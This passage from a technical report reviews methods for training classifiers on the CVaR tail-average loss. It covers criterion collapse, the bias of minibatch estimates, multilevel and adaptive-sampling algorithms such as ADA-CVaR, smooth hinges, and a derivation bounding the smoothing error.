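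Only the last step depends on α. Zhai and colleagues set η = 1, so each earlier mistake multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7. They tested the algorithm on COMPAS, a table of data on reoffending, and on the image data sets CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 100 models for COMPAS and CIFAR-10 and 50 for the other two, and repeated each experiment five times.

Zhai and colleagues plot CVaR against α. On all four data sets, the mixture had a much lower test CVaR than a single ERM model when α was small. When α was large, the two were nearly equal because the linear programme put almost all the probability on the first model, the ERM model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CVaR improved only slowly after the first 30 models, and training 30 models took three to six times as long as ERM. Their theory requires at least 500 models to guarantee a training CVaR within 0.1 of its target on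 50,000 examples.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from boosting. A mixture has an advantage over a single model on this measure simply because it is random, and the experiments did not include a random mixture of independently trained ERM models. Zhai and colleagues also note that their mixtures improve tail performance by lowering accuracy on the majority.

### Cross-entropy in place of the error count

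Classifiers are rarely trained on the 0/1 loss, and the formula min(1, e/α) does not apply to cross-entropy. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) examined when the theorem still holds. He uses "criterion collapse" for cases where optimising one criterion also optimises another. Under the 0/1 loss, he found that the collapse extends beyond CVaR and DRO to quantiles such as VaR and to the tilted loss, (1/γ) · log(mean of exp(γℓ)), which emphasises large losses more as γ grows.

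With cross-entropy, the answer depends on how flexible the classifier is. Holland constructs an example with only two available classifiers, which always disagree. Suppose A is right on 90% of the data and B on the other 10%, and the 10% lie twice as far from the boundary. With suitable distances, the losses are:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| Loss on the 90% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
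| Loss on the 10% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2.07 | 2.13 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 4.02 | 2.13 |

ERM and CVaR training at α = 0.2 both select A. At α = 0.1, CVaR training selects B because B's mistakes are less confident, even though B is wrong nine times out of ten, a far higher error rate than A's.

Holland proved that the collapse returns for many criteria when the classifier can represent any function. Minimising any of these criteria also minimises the error rate. His theorem covers two-class problems and the usual convex loss surrogates, including the logistic loss. The criterion must have the threshold form, but with a smooth, strictly increasing function in place of the hinge. The tilted loss meets this condition, but CVaR does not because the hinge is flat below zero.

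Fan and colleagues had already proved a result that partly fills this gap. They used base-2 logarithms, which make the loss at the decision boundary 1. They showed that the ideal CVaR classifier makes the same decisions as the classifier with the fewest errors if α is larger than the lowest achievable mean loss, but not if α is smaller than the lowest achievable error rate. The proof depends on whether the threshold τ is below the loss at the boundary. If it is, examples near the boundary still affect training. If τ is above that loss, the objective is flat near the boundary, so moving these examples to the correct side does not lower it.

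Tail training can change a classifier's decisions or only its confidence, depending on α. Suppose 97% of payments are legitimate, 3% are fraudulent, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. ERM assigns each payment a probability of 0.97 of being legitimate. At α = 10%, the tail contains all the frauds and seven legitimate payments for every three frauds, so the best probability is 0.70. The classifier is less confident but makes the same decision. At α = 5%, any probability above 0.5 would put more frauds than legitimate payments in the tail, so the best probability is exactly 0.5 and the classifier favors neither class. This happens once α falls to 6%, twice the share of frauds.

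Hu and colleagues proved a related result for two-class models of any kind, including neural networks. Wherever DRO training converges, ERM could also converge if it used a steeper loss, one whose slope is multiplied by a factor that grows with the loss. The threshold form of CVaR shows this directly, because with τ fixed at its final value, the objective is ERM on max(ℓ − τ, 0)/α, apart from a constant. Tail training therefore amounts to choosing a different surrogate loss, and most surrogates are meant to minimize the same quantity, the error rate on the training distribution.

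Holland also studied criteria that can avoid the collapse. Flooding keeps the mean loss close to a chosen level by reversing the direction of training whenever the mean falls below it. SoftAD applies a similar rule to each example but changes direction gradually. He proved that for some levels, no classifier with the lowest error rate is optimal under these criteria. This is weak evidence about whether they are useful, because the proof for SoftAD uses a level so high that a classifier that is wrong on every example meets it perfectly.

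His experiments compared five methods on four image data sets, with ten settings for each method and five repetitions. In each case he kept the setting with the best accuracy on validation data. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all five methods. The settings he kept for CVaR correspond to these average tail fractions:

| Data set | Average α selected for CVaR |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 |
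| SVHN | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.54 |

The most accurate versions of CVaR training thus averaged over more than half of the examples. For the tilted loss, the best setting was γ = 0, which is ERM, in every repetition on every data set. Flooding and SoftAD generally reached a lower average test cross-entropy than the other methods. Tail training did not improve accuracy in this experiment, but because Holland selected settings by accuracy, it remains unclear whether a smaller α would have improved the worst test cases.

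### Networks that fit every training example

All of Holland's methods reached almost perfect training accuracy, which may explain why they differed so little. If a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to the correct class of every training example, every loss is 0.001, CVaR is 0.001 for every α, and neither ERM nor CVaR training has much left to reduce. The network may still fail badly on new examples, but reweighting the training losses cannot target failures that do not appear in them. By contrast, most of the linear classifiers of Fan and colleagues still misclassified more than a tenth of the test examples. A linear boundary usually cannot fit every training example, so the choice of tail could change the result.

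Sagawa and colleagues described this problem in 2020 for group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss among several predefined groups. As Zhai and colleagues summarise it, a network with no training errors brings both the average and the worst-case training loss to zero, so training does not focus on the worst case in the population. Sagawa and colleagues stressed regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

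A small example shows why a limit on the weights makes the choice of objective matter again. Suppose 95% of examples depend on one feature and 5% on another, and the model has one weight for each, u and v. The losses are log(1 + exp(−u)) for the common examples and log(1 + exp(−v)) for the rare ones. Without a limit, both weights can grow indefinitely and both losses approach zero under either objective. With the limit u² + v² ≤ 18, a larger u leaves less room for v:

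| Objective | u | v | Common loss | Rare loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.90 | 1.66 | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.028 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

CVaR training cuts the loss on the rare examples by almost three quarters and raises the mean loss by about three quarters. Both models classify every training example correctly, so the training error does not change. Any benefit would appear only on new data, where the larger v leaves the rare examples further from the decision boundary.

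## Why small-batch training of the tail average fails, 2019 to 2020

Even when the tail average favours a different classifier from the mean, training has to find it. Neural networks learn from minibatches of perhaps 32 or 128 examples. This works well for ERM because the gradient over a random minibatch is correct on average. For CVaR, there are two ways to use a minibatch of m examples. One is to keep a running threshold τ and apply the threshold form to the m losses, which gives gradients that are correct on average but very noisy. The other is to treat the minibatch as the whole training set and take the gradient of its own tail average, the batch CVaR. This gives steadier gradients, but of a slightly wrong objective.

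### Gradients that jump

Gradient descent settles at a minimum because the gradient normally shrinks as the parameters approach it. Suppose a model has one parameter w and two training examples with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The mean loss is w² + 1 and its gradient is 2w, so with a step size of 0.1 each step multiplies w by 0.8 and w approaches the minimum at 0.

CVaR at α = 0.5 is the larger of the two losses. It also has its minimum at w = 0, but its gradient is about +2 just right of 0 and about −2 just left of it. With the same step size, w ends up alternating between 0.11 and −0.11, where CVaR is 1.23 instead of its minimum of 1. A step size of 0.01 brings CVaR down to 1.02 but takes about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

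The gradient jumps less when the tail holds more examples. With 10,000 payments and α = 0.05, each tail example has a weight of 1/500, so the gradient hardly changes when two examples swap places at the threshold. At the same α, the tail of a batch of 32 holds only 1.6 examples, so the worst example has 62.5% of the weight and the second worst has 37.5%. If the second and third worst swap places, the full 37.5% shifts from one example to the other.

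### Mostly zero, occasionally very large

In the threshold form, only examples with loss above τ contribute to the model's gradient, and each counts 1/α times as much as under ERM. At α = 0.01, with τ at the correct value, a batch of 32 has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of containing no tail example, in which case the model's parameters do not move. In another 23% of steps, the batch contains one tail example, whose gradient counts 100 times as much as under ERM.

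These steps are correct on average but vary widely. If every tail example had the same gradient g, the batch gradient would have a mean of g and a standard deviation of 1.76g. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean would take a batch of 9,900 examples. Curi and colleagues found that learning rates suitable for ERM usually caused numerical overflow when they trained on the threshold form. They had to use much smaller rates, which slowed training further.

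### Why a batch underestimates the tail

Batch CVaR always produces a gradient, but that gradient can come from examples outside the tail. At α = 0.01, the batch CVaR of 32 examples is the largest loss among them. In 72% of batches, that loss belongs to an example outside the worst 1% of the data.

Batch CVaR is therefore too low on average. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the true CVaR is 0.95, the middle of the interval from 0.9 to 1. The j-th largest of m losses has a mean of 1 − j/(m + 1), so the largest of ten losses has a mean of 10/11, or about 0.909. The ten largest of 100 losses have a mean of about 0.946. Whenever αm is a whole number, the shortfall is (1 − α)/(2(m + 1)), which falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

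The shortfall is much larger when severe losses are rare and the rest are negligible. The last column of this table is for a loss of 1 on 10% of examples and 0 on the others, again at α = 0.1:

| Batch size | Average batch CVaR, even losses (true value 0.95) | Average batch CVaR, all-or-nothing losses (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.946 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

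The threshold form shows why batch CVaR is, on average, never higher than the true CVaR. For any fixed τ, the batch version of F is correct on average. But batch CVaR uses whichever τ gives the lowest F for that batch, and the average of these minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average.

Underestimating the tail average does no harm if the error is the same for every model, but unequal errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has the evenly spread losses and model B has a loss of 1.2 on 10% of examples and 0 elsewhere. B has the worse tail average, 1.2 against 0.95 for A. With batches of ten, B's average batch CVaR is 0.78, against 0.91 for A, so training would select B. Batches of 100 restore the correct order.

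Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved general limits on the shortfall and the noise. If all losses lie between 0 and B, then

0 ≤ CVaR − average batch CVaR ≤ C · B · min(1, 1/√(αm)),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the data or the model. All-or-nothing losses shrink at exactly this rate, so no better bound holds in general. If the quantiles of the loss rise by at most L per unit of probability, as they do with L = 1 for evenly spread losses, the shortfall is at most C · L/m. For CVaR, the quantiles need to behave this way only near the threshold. The variance of the batch CVaR gradient is at most C · G²/(αm), where G is the largest gradient that one example can have. None of these bounds requires a convex loss.

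A batch of m examples contains αm tail examples on average. At α = 0.01 and m = 32, that is 0.32, and the general bound then allows a shortfall as large as the whole range of the losses. A batch would need 3,200 examples to contain 32 tail examples on average.

### A threshold that has to follow the model

The right τ is the VaR of the current model, which changes as the model learns, so gradient descent has to update τ too. Each update uses the slope of F in τ, computed on the batch instead of the full data set. At α = 0.01 and m = 32, a batch with no tail example lowers τ by the learning rate, and a batch with one tail example raises it by 2.1 times the learning rate.

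If the threshold τ is too high, the model can stop learning. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and every loss has fallen below τ. The model then gets no gradient, and τ falls by 0.01 per step, so a threshold that is 0.5 too high can halt learning for 50 steps. If τ is below every loss, as it is when training starts from τ = 0, each example counts 100 times. The model then takes a step 100 times larger than under ERM, and τ rises by 0.99 in that one step, possibly far past its target. A separate learning rate for τ can reduce one of these problems but makes the other worse. Recomputing τ from each batch removes the need to track it, but the result is batch CVaR, with its shortfall.

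### The multilevel correction

Levy and colleagues reduce the shortfall without paying for a large batch at every step. They adapted a method by Blanchet and Glynn that uses small batches most of the time and occasionally a large one to correct them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The highest level takes whatever probability remains.
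2. Draw 2ᴶ · m₀ examples, where m₀ is a small base size.
3. Compute the batch CVaR gradient on all of these examples, then on each half separately, and subtract the average of the two halves from the whole.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of the level drawn, and add it to the gradient from the first m₀ examples.

The difference at each level is, on average, the change that comes from doubling the batch. Dividing by the probability makes up for how seldom the level occurs, so every doubling counts once in full. The same arithmetic applies to the value of CVaR, which is easier to follow than a gradient. For evenly spread losses, α = 0.1, m₀ = 10 and three levels:

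| Level | Probability | Examples drawn | Average difference | Difference ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | 0.0195 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 40 | 0.0105 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 80 | 0.0054 | 0.022 |

The average correction of 0.035 raises the base value from 0.909 to 0.944, the average for a batch of 80, while the procedure draws an average of only 40 examples per step. The reduction in examples grows with the number of levels. With nine levels, an average of 100 examples gives the accuracy of a batch of 5,120. But the highest of the nine levels occurs once in 256 steps, and its correction is then multiplied by 256, which adds noise.

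For convex losses, Levy and colleagues counted how many single-example gradients each method needs to come within a given distance of the lowest CVaR. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case guarantee for gradient descent on the threshold form requires 1/α² times as many gradients as ERM, or 10,000 times as many at α = 0.01. The multilevel method needs 1/α times as many, or 100 times as many at the same α. They also proved that no method that learns from randomly drawn examples can improve on the 1/α factor in the worst case.

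The experiments by Levy and colleagues still favoured plain batches. They used CVaR and two other DRO objectives to train linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. The data sets were ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. With few exceptions, batches larger than ten came close to the best value of the training objective. To get within 2% of that value, using the full data set at every step took 27 to 36 times as much computation on ImageNet as batches of 50 to 5,000, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. The multilevel method converged much more slowly than plain batches because of its noise. In their timings for one of the other DRO objectives, it had not come within 2% of the best value on either data set by the end of the run.

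Small batches worked better than the theory suggested. Levy and colleagues found that the shortfall was consistent with their bounds, but that the models minimising batch CVaR and true CVaR were more alike than expected. This evidence comes from linear classifiers on fixed features, where the objective is convex, so it does not show that batches of ten would suffice for a deep network.

Across the three objectives, DRO training lowered the loss on the worst digit subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with almost no increase in average loss. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about four percentage points and lowered average accuracy by about one. The gains were mainly in loss rather than in the number of errors, as expected from the collapse theorem.

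### ADA-CVaR: drawing the hard examples more often

Curi and colleagues changed which examples enter the batch. At α = 0.01, almost all the examples in a uniformly sampled batch contribute nothing to the threshold form, so sampling from the tail would take less computation. But finding the tail requires the loss of every example, and the losses change at each step.

Their algorithm, ADA-CVaR, starts from the weight form and treats training as a game. A learner adjusts the model's parameters to lower the weighted average loss, and a sampler adjusts the example weights q to raise it. The weights also serve as the probabilities of drawing each example. With k equal to αn rounded down, the algorithm runs as follows:

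1. Give every example a score of 1.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities. Imagine drawing a random subset of k examples, where the chance of each subset is proportional to the product of its members' scores. The probability qᵢ is the chance that example i is in the subset, divided by k.
3. Draw an example according to q and take an ordinary gradient step on its loss.
4. Divide the example's new loss by qᵢ, multiply the result by the sampler's learning rate η, and multiply the example's score by the exponential of that product.
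5. Return to step 2.

Step 2 keeps the weights within the limits of the weight form. An example's chance of being in the subset cannot exceed 1, so qᵢ cannot exceed 1/k. At the start, every example is equally likely to be drawn, so the algorithm is ERM. As scores diverge, it draws more often from the tail. Dividing by qᵢ in step 4 corrects for the fact that the losses of rarely drawn examples are observed less often. The gradients in step 3 are the same size as under ERM, with no factor of 1/α, and the algorithm doesn't need to track τ.

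Computing the probabilities exactly would take on the order of αn³ operations. Curi and colleagues use an approximation in which the subset has k members only on average, which makes each example's probability a simple function of its own score. With a tree-shaped index, drawing an example then takes on the order of log n operations, and memory use grows linearly with n. In their deep-learning experiments, one pass through the training set took about as long as with ERM.

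The sampler must still adapt as the model changes, and the guarantee reflects this. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected CVaR after T draws exceeds the minimum by at most a constant multiple of √(n · log n / T), plus a term for the learner's failure to find the best parameters. With 50,000 examples and a constant of 1, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 54 million draws, or more than 1,000 epochs. The algorithm learned far faster in practice, so this theorem does not explain its results.

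### What ADA-CVaR achieved on deep networks

Curi and colleagues compared ADA-CVaR with ERM, the plain threshold form and a softened version of that form without the kink. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

Curi and colleagues report that ADA-CVaR reached 85% accuracy on the training set in 7 epochs, ERM in 9 and the softened form in 21, while the plain threshold form never passed 70%. They do not name the data set, but it was most likely CIFAR-10, since the plain threshold form reached 99% test accuracy on the other two data sets. The two threshold methods needed lower learning rates to avoid overflow, which explains at least part of their delay.

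The test results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, make the comparison less one-sided:

| | ADA-CVaR | Threshold form | Softened threshold form | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 59% | 86% | 94% |
| Mean loss | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| CVaR | 2.36 | 2.02 | 2.79 | 2.49 |

The threshold form had the worst accuracy but the best CVaR, the quantity it was meant to minimise. A classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of log 10 = 2.30 on every image, and so a CVaR of 2.30, slightly better than ADA-CVaR's. When the tail contains many confident mistakes, hedging lowers CVaR, as in the example of the indistinguishable frauds. The threshold form's low accuracy is therefore partly a result of the objective, and not only of noisy gradients. Fashion-MNIST gives clearer evidence of an optimisation failure, because there the threshold form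 had a CVaR of 0.67, against 0.38 for ERM and 0.31 for ADA-CVaR.

Logistic regression on eight smaller data sets showed the same pattern as CIFAR-10. The threshold form had a lower test CVaR than ADA-CVaR on seven of them and lower accuracy on all eight. On Adult, a set of census records, it had an accuracy of 71% and a CVaR of 0.70, close to the log 2 = 0.69 of a classifier that always predicts a probability of 0.5. ADA-CVaR had an accuracy of 85% and a CVaR of 1.95, while ERM had the same accuracy and a CVaR of 3.13. ADA-CVaR's predictions seem to be useful partly because it stops short of the CVaR minimum. Curi and colleagues chose every classifier's settings by validation accuracy, which would favour such a compromise.

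Curi and colleagues also trained on versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were much rarer than others, and tested on the balanced original. With α = 0.1, ADA-CVaR was the most accurate method at every degree of imbalance. Its lead over ERM was large with the VGG-16 network and small with ResNet-18. They suggest that ResNet-18 may have fitted the training data almost perfectly.

### Later work on choosing the sample

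ADA-CVaR changes the objective gradually because it draws hard examples more often without correcting for it. Importance sampling also draws tail examples more often, but it scales down their contributions to match, so the threshold form stays correct on average. If half of all draws came from the worst 1%, each of those examples would have a weight of 2 in the gradient instead of 100, and if they all had the same gradient, the variance would fall by a factor of 99. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, describe how to choose such a sampling distribution and update it as the solution changes. Their methods suit simulations, where the analyst knows the probability distribution of the inputs and can work out which inputs cause large losses. With a fixed set of images, the programmer has to estimate which examples are in the tail, which is again a tracking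 problem.

Tracking is easier with fewer scores. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) score classes instead of individual examples. They choose the class uniformly at random for half of the draws and favour classes with high losses for the other half. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, this means every class is drawn at least 2,500 times per epoch on average, while a single image is drawn about once. Their convergence guarantee therefore depends on the number of classes instead of the number of examples.

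They tested the method in adversarial training, where the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The table shows test accuracy on such altered images from CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Adaptive sampling of single examples | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| CVaR over classes | 51.7% | 24.4% |
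| Adaptive sampling of classes | 50.1% | 32.0% |

The example-level sampler in this table, which targets the single largest loss (the extreme case of ADA-CVaR, with k = 1), barely helped the worst class. Sampling by class raised the worst class by 8.5 points and lowered the average by 1.3. But Pethick and colleagues minimise the average loss of the worst class rather than the average over the worst examples, so hard examples scattered across several classes get no extra weight. A detector has two classes, so sampling by class would only adjust the balance between harmful and harmless inputs.

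## Smoothing the hinge and bounding the error, 2006 to 2020

Changing how examples are sampled does not remove the kink in the threshold form, where an example's weight jumps from zero to full as its loss passes τ. A smooth hinge makes the weight rise gradually around τ instead, over a range set by the smoothing width ε. The objective then has a gradient everywhere but no longer equals CVaR exactly.

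### Two smooth hinges

Alexander, Coleman and Li smoothed the hinge in *Minimizing CVaR and VaR for a portfolio of derivatives* (2006) and in a companion chapter, *Derivative Portfolio Hedging Based on CVaR* (2003). They wanted to avoid the linear programme, whose size grows with the number of simulated scenarios. The smoothed problem has one variable per instrument, plus τ. At α = 0.01, with 200 instruments and 25,000 scenarios, solving it took 838 seconds of computing time, compared with 10,784 for a linear-programming package.

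Their hinge joins the two straight pieces of max(s, 0) with a parabola:

ρ(s) = 0 if s ≤ −ε; (s + ε)²/(4ε) if −ε ≤ s ≤ ε; s if s ≥ ε.

The other standard choice is the softplus:

ρ(s) = ε · log(1 + exp(s/ε)).

Both lie on or above the hinge, and the gap is largest at the kink, s = 0. Curvature here means how fast the slope changes.

| | Piecewise quadratic | Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap above the hinge | ε/4 | ε · log 2 ≈ 0.69ε |
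| Slope near the kink | (s + ε)/(2ε) | 1/(1 + exp(−s/ε)) |
| Largest curvature | 1/(2ε) | 1/(4ε) |
| Equal to the hinge | when s is at least ε from zero | nowhere |

Tarnopolskaya and Zhu (2011), in *CVaR-minimising hedging by a smoothing method*, reviewed six smooth hinges from the literature and found that only three were distinct: the quadratic, the softplus and one built on a square root. They used each to hedge an option and compared the results with the linear-programming solution. At the same ε, the quadratic came closest to that solution.

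Part of the quadratic's lead in accuracy comes from scaling. Tarnopolskaya and Zhu used a version whose curved part is only ε wide, so its gap at the kink is ε/8, compared with 0.69ε for the softplus and ε for the square-root hinge. If the widths are adjusted to give all three the same curvature, the gaps are in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 2, so the quadratic is still the most accurate, but by much less.

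The softplus also failed in their program for ε below 0.014, because exp(s/ε) became too large for the computer to represent. The equivalent formula max(s, 0) + ε · log(1 + exp(−|s|/ε)) avoids this because it never takes the exponential of a positive number.

### How smoothing changes the weights

Putting a smooth hinge into the threshold form gives

F_ε(w, τ) = τ + (1/(αn)) · [ρ(ℓ₁(w) − τ) + … + ρ(ℓₙ(w) − τ)].

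The slope of the softplus is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at z = 0. The gradient of F_ε in the model's parameters is therefore the average over all examples of

(1/α) · σ((ℓᵢ − τ)/ε) · (gradient of ℓᵢ).

An example whose loss is far above the threshold τ gets its full weight, 1/α times what it has under ERM, as with the exact hinge. An example with loss τ gets half the full weight, and one with loss τ − 2ε gets about an eighth of it. With the quadratic, a linear ramp from 0 to 1 replaces the sigmoid, and examples with losses more than ε below τ get zero weight.

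The slope of F_ε in τ is 1 − s/α, where s is the average of the sigmoids σ((ℓᵢ − τ)/ε). The slope is zero at the minimizing τ, so s = α there. The weights qᵢ = σ((ℓᵢ − τ)/ε)/(αn) then sum to 1, and none exceeds the cap of 1/(αn), so they satisfy the constraints of the weight form.

For the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, where CVaR is 1.65, minimising over τ gives:

| Hinge | ε | Best τ | Smoothed value | Weight on 2.10 | on 1.20 | on 0.60 | on 0.30 | on the other six |
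|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.60 to 1.20 | 1.650 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 1.650 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.655 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.670 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.120 | 0.407 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.239 |

At ε = 0.1 both hinges are nearly exact, because the second- and third-worst losses are 0.6 apart and few losses fall near the threshold. At ε = 0.5 the quadratic moves a tenth of the weight to the third-worst example. The softplus gives almost a quarter of the weight to the six easiest examples, and its value of 2.12 is higher than the largest loss, so it cannot be a weighted average of the losses. The average loss under the softplus weights is 1.21, and the smoothing itself adds the remaining 0.91, which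 the error bound below accounts for.

Smoothing can also remove the ambiguity in τ. *On the Global Minimization of the Value-at-Risk* uses smooth hinges for which the best τ is unique and varies smoothly with the decision variables. Minimising VaR then becomes a smooth problem, though still not a convex one. The softplus is one such hinge, but the quadratic need not be, as the interval from 0.70 to 1.10 in the table shows.

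### Soma and Yoshida's algorithm

Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, brought the smooth hinge to classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch method used for ERM. They could prove a guarantee with the exact hinge for a single pass over the data, but they smoothed it because, for repeated passes, they relied on an earlier analysis of SGD that requires a smooth objective.

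Their minibatch algorithm updates the model and the threshold together:

1. Choose a step size η and a smoothing width ε, and start from any permitted w and any τ between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a minibatch at random and compute the gradient of F_ε on it, in both w and τ.
3. Take a step of size η against the gradient. If this leads outside the permitted range, move to the nearest permitted point.
4. After the last step, return the average of all the values of w along the way.

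The largest safe step size depends on how fast the gradient can change. Soma and Yoshida assume that each loss changes by at most G per unit of distance in w, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit. They show that the gradient of F_ε then changes by at most

(β + 2G²/ε)/α

per unit of distance. The β comes from the loss itself and the term 2G²/ε from the bend in the hinge, while dividing by α reflects the extra weight of tail examples. Halving ε doubles the hinge's contribution. Their bound allows the hinge a curvature of 2/ε, which is four times the true figure for the quadratic and eight times that for the softplus, so somewhat larger steps are often safe.

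For neural networks and other models with nonconvex losses, they give a variant that makes one pass over the data and returns the parameters from a randomly chosen step instead of the average. They also give guarantees on how well the results carry over to new data, which are relevant to how much data tail-risk training needs.

### What their experiments compared

Soma and Yoshida tested the minibatch algorithm on logistic and linear regression, using the standard data sets supplied with scikit-learn and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They compared it with plain SGD on the average loss and SGD on batch CVaR. All three methods used batches of 512 examples and ran for 100 epochs.

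The smoothed method reached a much lower CVaR than plain SGD and a slightly lower one than batch CVaR. Accuracy on the classification tasks followed a similar pattern, and the average loss was comparable to that of plain SGD on many tasks. On scikit-learn's digits data, the smoothed method did best on all three measures. Soma and Yoshida attribute the gain in accuracy to the link between large losses and errors, since an example with a small enough loss is always classified correctly.

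With such large batches, a narrow lead over batch CVaR would be expected. At α = 0.05, a batch of 512 contains about 26 tail examples on average, enough to keep the shortfall of batch CVaR small. A batch of 32 would have been a harder test. Soma and Yoshida chose each method's step size and weight decay by average loss on the validation data and reported results on the same data. Choosing by average loss doesn't particularly favor a tail objective, but without a separate test set the reported figures may be somewhat optimistic for every method. They list the step sizes they tried but not the value of ε, so the experiments do not show how much the smoothing contributed.

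They repeated the comparison with a small three-layer neural network. Results were less favourable with deeper networks. When Curi and colleagues tried the softened threshold form on CIFAR-10, it had a worse CVaR than ERM. Smoothing removes the jump at the threshold but does not increase the number of tail examples in a batch.

Later work nevertheless kept the smooth hinge as a tool for theory. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) constructs a smoothed CVaR for nonconvex losses and proves that plain SGD converges on it. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) uses a mix of smoothed CVaR and the average loss to train models across many separate data holders. Its analysis holds for any smooth hinge within a set distance of the exact one.

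### How far the smoothed value can be from CVaR

Soma and Yoshida require a smooth hinge to be at most ε above the exact one, and both standard choices, the quadratic and the softplus, satisfy this. Their Lemma 3.4 states that the smoothed objective is then also at most ε above the exact objective, for every example and every τ. But the threshold form divides the hinge by α, so the gap can be as large as ε/α. For an example exactly at the threshold, the gap is ε/(4α) with the quadratic and ε(log 2)/α with the softplus, or 5ε and 13.9ε at α = 0.05. *Adaptive sampling strategies for risk-averse stochastic optimization with constraints* (2020) includes the factor 1/α and bounds the error of its smoothed CVaR by ε(log 2)/α.

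That bound is valid but usually far too large, because it applies to a fixed τ. CVaR is the minimum over τ, and at the minimum few examples can lie where the gap is largest. Soma and Yoshida state in Lemma 3.5 that the gap after minimisation is at most ε. The derivation below, which is original to this report and not a published correction, shows that the lemma holds for the quadratic but can fail for the softplus.

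The derivation starts by writing each smooth hinge as a maximum over a weight t between 0 and 1:

ρ(s) = max over t of [t · s + ε · b(t)].

Without the term b(t), the best choice would be t = 1 for positive s and t = 0 for negative s, which gives the exact hinge. The term b(t) is a bonus for weights in between:

- For the quadratic, b(t) = t(1 − t). Setting the derivative in t to zero gives t = (s + ε)/(2ε), and substituting this gives (s + ε)²/(4ε). If s is more than ε from zero, the best t is 0 or 1 and the bonus is zero.
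- For the softplus, b(t) = H(t) = −t · log t − (1 − t) · log(1 − t). The best t is σ(s/ε), and substituting it gives −ε · log(1 − t), which equals ε · log(1 + exp(s/ε)).

In both cases the best t is the slope of the smooth hinge. Let tᵢ be its value for example i at the best τ. The average of the tᵢ is then α, as shown above, so the terms containing τ cancel in F_ε. With qᵢ = tᵢ/(αn), what remains is

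smoothed CVaR = (q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ) + (ε/α) · (average of the b(tᵢ)).

The weights qᵢ obey the rules of the weight form, so the weighted average of the losses is at most CVaR. The function b is concave, meaning that its graph never runs below a line between two of its points. The average of the b(tᵢ) is therefore at most b of the average, which is b(α). Since a smooth hinge is never below the exact one, smoothed CVaR is also never below CVaR. Together,

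CVaR ≤ smoothed CVaR ≤ CVaR + ε · b(α)/α.

For the quadratic, the largest possible gap is ε(1 − α), which is always below ε. For the softplus it is ε · H(α)/α. This can be written as

ε · [log(1/α) + ((1 − α)/α) · log(1/(1 − α))],

and the second term in the brackets is at most 1, because log(1/(1 − α)) is at most α/(1 − α). The softplus gap is therefore at most ε(1 + log(1/α)), which grows only slowly as the tail shrinks.

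| α | Quadratic, fixed τ | Quadratic, best τ | Softplus, fixed τ | Softplus, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50ε | 0.50ε | 1.39ε | 1.39ε |
| 0.2 | 1.25ε | 0.80ε | 3.47ε | 2.50ε |
| 0.05 | 5.00ε | 0.95ε | 13.9ε | 3.97ε |
| 0.01 | 25.0ε | 0.99ε | 69.3ε | 5.60ε |

No smaller bound holds for all sets of losses, because equal losses reach these limits exactly. If every loss is the same, every tᵢ is α, the weighted average of the losses equals CVaR, and the average bonus is b(α). For example, if every loss is 0.5, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, then CVaR is 0.5, and the smoothed value is 0.595 with the quadratic and 0.897 with the softplus. The upper bound from Lemma 3.5 is 0.6. When losses are equal, the softplus value exceeds the lemma's bound whenever α is below about 0.65, which includes nearly every tail fraction of practical interest.

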